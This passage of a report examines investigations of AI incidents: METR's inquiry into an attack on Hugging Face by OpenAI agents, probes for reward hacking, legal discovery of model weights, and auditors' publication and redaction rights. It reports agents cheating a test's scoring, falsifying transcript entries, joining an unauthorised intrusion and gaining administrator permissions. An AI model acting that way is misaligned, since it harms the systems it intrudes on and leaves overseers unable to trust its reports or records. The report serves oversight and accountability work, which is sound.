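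The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for production?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the main events, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

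OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data from the company. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

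They also couldn't query the main model involved, an unreleased research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore had extensive outside-the-box access but not even black-box access to this model. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.

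#### What METR established

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the main model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The test's design contributed to this, because an agent given an impossible task has a reason to look for another way to pass, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task demands.

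The extra visits made these findings much stronger. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can show what some attackers did, but is a poor guide to how typical they were. For the third visit, OpenAI added a broader, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that covered most of the agents on the board. The researchers then took 100 random messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

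#### What it could not establish

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but better ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on a system that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. A copy made a week earlier would have left much less doubt.

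The three researchers had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were examining. METR found no sign that the analysing agents had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Checking a sample with an unrelated model would have reduced this risk.

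The terms ruled out other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations after incidents to cover root causes, which could take weeks or months, but accepts that a quicker, narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts. The Hugging Face investigation was the quicker kind. The most informative experiment would have been to change one condition, such as making the impossible tasks possible, and see whether the agents still cheated. The researchers couldn't run it without the main model.

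METR also disclosed that its worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, but Bak-Coleman warned about this pressure on invited auditors.

### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR also agreed to look into incidents involving Anthropic's agents. If it can use the access its embedded team already has at Anthropic, its investigators can search for records themselves and notice when a transcript is missing. At OpenAI, they had to discover the gaps and then ask for more records. With standing access, they also don't have to negotiate access after an incident.

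Broad access to documents still may not include the model's activations. The inquiry could explain why staff ignored an alert without explaining what the model was computing when it caused the alert. Anthropic also has a continuing relationship with METR, so readers have as much reason to ask who chose the questions and the dates as they do in OpenAI's case.

### What model internals could add

Goodfire calls its work on model internals at OpenAI "model forensics". That work involves monitoring and debugging training, which is broader than reconstructing one incident, but it could show how the behaviour arose, a question that METR's terms excluded.

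Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect it. An investigator could run such a probe over a transcript to find where the signal first appears. If it appears before the agent's written reasoning mentions cheating, that reasoning is probably incomplete.

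Investigators may also be able to trace the behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire did this for unwanted behaviour in a separate project, using the fully open training materials of Ai2, a nonprofit AI lab (Ai2, 2026). The method requires the training data as well as the weights, so owners of closed models would have to provide both.

Few companies save activations, because the files are so large, but investigators can usually recompute them later by running the saved text through the same weights. This requires preserving the exact version of the model. OpenAI's encryption of the main model could help with that if the company kept an intact copy and the key.

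#### Why the other side may dispute it

Recomputed activations depend on the saved text. If an agent falsified a tool's output, its activations can show how the model processed that output, but only the computer's own records can show which command actually ran.

A probe can also detect information that the model didn't use. An investigator can test for this by suppressing the signal and checking whether the behaviour stops. An opposing expert could argue that the change damaged the model in some other way, so the investigator should also try random changes of the same size. Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar behaviour, as lie detectors did in experiments by Goyal and colleagues.

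Someone who searches long enough will find a pattern by chance. An expert who tests 20 concepts in each of 80 layers runs 1,600 tests. With a 1% false alarm rate, about 16 would appear significant even if none of the concepts was related to the incident. The expert should choose the concepts and layers before looking at the evidence, or confirm the result on sessions set aside for this.

A US federal judge will admit expert evidence only if it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether other specialists accept it. Evidence from a probe with a measured error rate on similar incidents has a reasonable chance of being admitted, and a better chance than an expert's claim that one group of strong activations proves the model "intended" to steal money.

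In most lawsuits, what the model's owner knew matters more than the model's intentions. An email from an engineer who saw a monitoring alert might show that the company ignored a warning, while an activation pattern can't show this if nobody examined it before the incident.

Goodfire's commercial ties would also come up in cross-examination. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic, and dates its talks with OpenAI's leaders to the summer when OpenAI's staff were trying to explain the breaches. OpenAI's lawyers could stress Anthropic's backing, while its opponents could stress the talks with OpenAI.

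### Getting access through a lawsuit

In US litigation, each side can demand evidence from the other during a stage called discovery. Under the federal rules, a party can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, a category broad enough to include a model. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportionate to the case. The other side normally has 30 days to reply. If it refuses, the requesting party can take the dispute to the judge.

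A trade secrecy objection rarely prevents inspection altogether, because the judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and what they may do with it. Such orders often reserve some material for outside lawyers and approved experts. The federal court for northern California publishes a template order for highly sensitive cases that lets the other side inspect source code on a secured computer, in a room much like the secure rooms described earlier. A judge could adapt those terms for model weights by also requiring enough computing power and approved software for recording activations.

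Before seeing the material, an expert agrees in writing to obey the order and use what they learn only for that case. Under the California model, the side that hired the expert must first disclose the expert's recent employers and funders, and the other side can object. An interpretability researcher who has consulted for a competing AI company may well face an objection. The expert usually has to return or destroy the material afterwards, so few academics could turn the work into a paper.

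English courts can also order disclosure and the inspection of property in dispute, and an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client paying them. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products, including AI and other software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who shows they have a plausible claim for an injury can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This could give owners a strong reason to let others examine a model, though the evidence requested must be necessary and proportionate.

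### *The New York Times v OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other newspapers brought similar cases. The litigation shows that even wealthy parties can wait a long time for access.

The newspapers' experts first searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search results on one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original file names and folders, and the newspapers' lawyers said the recovered data was useless for tracing their articles without them. They didn't accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. Daily copies controlled by the experts would have prevented most of the dispute.

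#### The dispute over 20 million conversations

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The order stopped applying to new conversations in September 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about how many conversations the newspapers could examine. The newspapers wanted 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed that it search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. It said more than 99.99% of the rest had nothing to do with the case.

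In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from all 20 million conversations and hand them over. Conversations that didn't reproduce any articles were still relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defense depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He held that the court didn't have to choose the least intrusive method, and that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave users enough protection.

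The ruling helps anyone who needs a representative sample rather than one the owner has selected. METR had the same problem with its first 285 transcripts. But the ruling concerns conversations, so a party asking for activations would also have to explain why the outputs weren't enough.

#### Inspecting the model

The parties also argued in late 2024 about a protocol for inspecting OpenAI's models. The newspapers' expert would query the models from a secured computer in a secured room. OpenAI wanted to limit the queries to $15,000 worth at its retail prices and charge half price after that. The Times estimated that it needed about $800,000 worth, and objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the actual cost of running them.

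The dispute was about how much black-box testing the newspapers could afford. As of January 2026, no widely reported order in the case had given their experts access to weights or activations. Queries and training data may be enough to test a claim that ChatGPT reproduces articles. White-box access would matter more if OpenAI argued that the articles were gone from its models, not just hidden by a filter.

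### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

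The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's demands in its title. Bonta describes OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance, and abatement means ending it. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue. Neither the opening of the complaint nor the press coverage mentions a demand for weights or activations, and nobody had reported a court order to hand them over by 5 December 2026.

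The state can still ask for them in discovery. California's rules let a plaintiff demand inspection and testing ten days after serving the defendant, who then has 30 days to respond. Even if the state served OpenAI on the day it sued, a response would not normally be due until late December. The most valuable item might be the encrypted research model that METR couldn't query. California claims the attack was foreseeable, so it could argue that it needs to test how readily the model misbehaved under the conditions OpenAI chose. OpenAI could reply that its own earlier test results are better evidence of what it knew, and safer to hand over.

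If California wins, the court could also appoint an outside monitor as part of an injunction. The wording of the order would determine whether the monitor could examine the models from the inside.

### Voluntary and court-ordered examination

| | Voluntary: METR at OpenAI | Court-ordered: *The New York Times v OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | On site 16 days after the period under investigation ended; report after 44 days | Order for the 20 million conversations upheld about two years after the suit began |
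| Independence | No fee, but OpenAI agreed the questions and METR wanted to preserve the relationship | The owner doesn't choose the experts, but the other side pays them |
| Depth | Raw reasoning and staff interviews; no access to the main model | Training data, conversations and queries; limited to what the copyright claims need |
| What becomes public | A detailed report, with redactions | Rulings and some filings; most evidence stays under the protective order |

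A voluntary examination is better for learning quickly how to prevent the next incident. METR's researchers saw raw reasoning from a live inquiry within weeks, which no court would have arranged so fast. A court is better when the owner disputes the facts or refuses to hand over something important. But the parties can settle, and then the public may never learn what the experts found. A federal judge can reduce the problem of partisan experts by appointing a neutral one, but judges rarely do.

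The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence after a plane crash and publishes its findings, but people suing for damages can't use its reports in court. Its investigators can concentrate on causes because their conclusions aren't used to decide who pays. The US has no equivalent body for AI, so an investigator invited by a model's owner can't promise that the findings will stay out of a lawsuit.

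METR's notes could become evidence in this way. Its private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. California could demand the private report from OpenAI or subpoena METR for it. If the two had a confidentiality agreement, a court would probably issue a protective order limiting disclosure of the report rather than refuse the demand.

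## Publishing findings when the owner can redact them

OpenAI could limit METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack to 30 extracts because METR had agreed to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Agreements that give an auditor confidential material usually give the owner some control over what the auditor publishes. The owner has a fair reason to want this control, since publishing even one chart carelessly could reveal its training methods to competitors. But readers can't inspect the evidence themselves, so they need to know how much the owner could have changed the report.

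### Five powers over a report

An agreement may give the owner any combination of these powers:

- **Prior review:** the owner reads a draft and comments, and the auditor may ignore the comments.
- **Approval:** the auditor can't publish until the owner agrees.
- **Veto:** the auditor can publish unless the owner forbids it.
- **Redaction:** the owner removes particular material, and the auditor publishes the rest.
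- **Delay:** the owner postpones publication.

Requiring the owner's approval differs from giving the owner a veto mainly when the owner doesn't reply. Without a reply, researchers can't publish a report that needs approval, but they can publish one that the owner can only veto.

In June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review.

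The summary included findings unfavorable to OpenAI, so OpenAI evidently didn't use its right of approval to suppress all bad news. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. METR considered neither estimate robust. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

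In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could then edit the summary. METR approved the final text, so Anthropic couldn't attribute to METR words that METR rejected, but readers still can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

In their October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. An unused veto can still affect a report, because an auditor who knows about it may write more cautiously from the start.

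### The negotiations over publication rights

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

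The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Another person told Reuters that evaluators may need information a company considers crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk. Careful drafting can't easily remove this overlap. For example, the amount of computing used to train a model may be both a trade secret and evidence of how quickly the company's models are improving.

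Anthropic announced its terms with METR two days after the Reuters story. It gave up the veto but kept the right to require narrow redactions. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR used its new freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

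According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It could point this out only because it had read the private version.

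### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The published terms don't specify who makes the final decision if Transluce objects to a redaction.

Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about, although its pilot includes at least one. If that model deceived its graders, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public. An unreleased model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so the same restriction would have kept most of METR's findings about the attack out of its public report.

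Apollo Research will publish two reports on its pilot. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Redactions could still do much of the same harm, because an unfavourable finding may depend entirely on confidential evidence.

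A stricter rule applies to staff interviews, which Apollo Research can use in its published findings only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a week in August, for example, Apollo Research would need OpenAI's attestation or other evidence, such as the system's logs, to publish that. The rule protects readers from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true and embarrassing. Apollo Research can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. It calls rights like these "meta-transparency" and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

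OpenAI can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. A delay can give engineers time to fix a flaw, but if the report comes out after the model has been replaced, it may be of little help to someone deciding whether to trust the new one.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, a week after finishing the work, METR also published a much longer assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs between them. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR neither requested nor received access to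 run the unreleased models, so this was outside-the-box work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The published evidence includes Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
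|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This estimate is less certain than the one for the overall rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

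#### The missing evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said this was because the confidential details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic had referred to narrow redactions in its October announcement. The redactions may have covered a narrow range of subjects, but they removed much of what a reader would need to check METR's conclusions.

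METR opened the assessment with a statement about the redactions and included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It described any other important gaps where they occurred in the text. Some were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The redactions matter more because the evidence did not clearly support one conclusion. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different figure. Brinsa quotes METR's acknowledgement that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

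Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. Readers were already drawing large conclusions from the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

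### The UK Parliament's request

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to provide either the unredacted assessment or an explanation of each redaction by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gave one general reason for all the redactions, saying that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic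 continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason to keep information from the public doesn't prevent a company from showing it privately to a parliamentary committee, which has to judge the risks to the country. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

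Byrne has the stronger argument so far. White's letter explains why competitors shouldn't see the evidence, but the committee doesn't compete with Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that parliamentary privilege allows a committee to publish evidence it receives. Letting a few members read the report in a secure room, without keeping a copy, would reduce both risks. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, but Parliament has little practical power to punish a refusal, especially when the documents are abroad.

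### What helps readers who can't see the evidence

The simplest remedy for redaction is to give auditors the right to say that something is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions. If auditors always include such a statement, readers can treat its absence as a warning. Readers can also use the noted exceptions to decide which conclusions to hold less firmly, though they still can't check those conclusions.

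An auditor can also say what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone. If the public evidence supports an estimate of 1.4 and the full evidence raises it to 2, a reader who knows both figures can see how much of the result depends on trusting the auditor.

The auditor can also deliver the full report to someone with authority over the company. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Managers then can't hide a bad result from the people who supervise them, but the public won't learn of it unless the committee acts or speaks. A regulator would be more independent, and the EU's AI Office may be able to demand the full version if it needs the report to assess compliance. The recipient would help readers more by stating publicly whether the redacted version was a fair summary.

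An outside arbiter could compare the full and redacted versions in confidence and rule on each disputed redaction. In 2025, METR read both versions of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's redaction decisions, but it did not make those decisions, as an arbiter would. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would have better reason to believe that the owner had removed secrets rather than embarrassing findings. The arbiter would need to understand the technical material and have no stake in the result, and few people meet both conditions.

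The following draft combines these remedies and could accompany the scope clause given earlier:

> **Publication.** The Auditor decides the methods, conclusions and wording of its report. The Owner has ten business days to comment on a draft and request redactions, and must give a reason for each request. It may request redaction only of trade secrets, personal data, security details that would help an attacker, and anything the law forbids the Auditor to publish. If the parties disagree, the Arbiter in Schedule 4 will read the full draft in confidence and decide within five business days. The Auditor may tell readers where it removed material, what kind it was and how the removal affects each conclusion. The Auditor may also give the full report in confidence to the Owner's board and to any regulator with authority over the Model. Trade-secret redactions expire after 12 months unless the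 Arbiter extends them. The Owner may delay publication only to fix a dangerous flaw, and for no more than 30 business days. Nothing in this agreement prevents anyone from telling a public authority about a suspected breach of the law or a serious danger.

An owner will probably resist the arbiter and the expiry date most. An auditor who has to give up both should keep the right to describe the redactions, because otherwise readers may not know that anything is missing.

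### Reporting a dangerous flaw

An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw should report it right away, without waiting to finish the full audit report. The auditor should usually tell the model's owner first, through its private security contact, because the owner can fix the model. The auditor should send the model version, the steps that reproduce the flaw, an estimate of its severity and a proposed publication date. If the flaw also affects other companies' models, the auditor should warn those companies too, but may first have to remove the original owner's secrets.

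If a model gives usable help with a biological weapon, the auditor should also contact the government, through CAISI in the US or the AI Security Institute in the UK, and ask for a secure channel before sending details. If someone is in immediate danger, the auditor should call the emergency services first. In California, SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, though the law defines those incidents narrowly.

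There is no general waiting period for publishing AI flaws. In ordinary software security, Google's Project Zero normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already exploiting it. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle reports of flaws, normally waits 45 days before publishing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI normally limits the delay in publishing to 30 business days, or about six weeks.

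How long an auditor should wait before publishing a flaw depends on the fix. An owner may be able to block a jailbreak with a filter within a day, but retraining the model could take months. The owner of an open-weight model can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so waiting mainly gives the organisations that use the model time to add their own protections. In either case, the auditor can announce the flaw and its severity first and publish the method later. It should never publish instructions for causing mass harm.

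### When a confidentiality agreement forbids speaking

Whistleblower laws can override a confidentiality agreement, but most protect only certain people who report certain things to certain recipients.

| Law | Who may be protected | What they may report | Main limit for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | A suspected violation of law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer | Doesn't cover lawful dangers or disclosure to the press |
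| US securities rules | Anyone who contacts the Securities and Exchange Commission | A possible violation of securities law, such as misleading investors about safety | Doesn't cover dangers unconnected with securities law |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's employees who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act, to authorities or certain people in the company | An outside auditor's staff probably don't qualify |
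| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors' staff, who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | A danger that breaks none of those laws isn't covered |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety | Overrides agreements with the worker's own employer, but not clearly one with the model's owner |

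The EU directive is probably the most useful to an outside auditor because it covers contractors' staff and no agreement can waive its protection. These staff can report to the company or go directly to an authority. The directive generally protects going public only if an earlier report to an authority brought no appropriate action in time, the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach properly.

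An auditor in the US who breaks a confidentiality agreement to report a dangerous model could have no statutory protection if the model breaks no law. The draft clause therefore also permits reports of serious danger. Without such a clause, the auditor should see a lawyer before disclosing anything.
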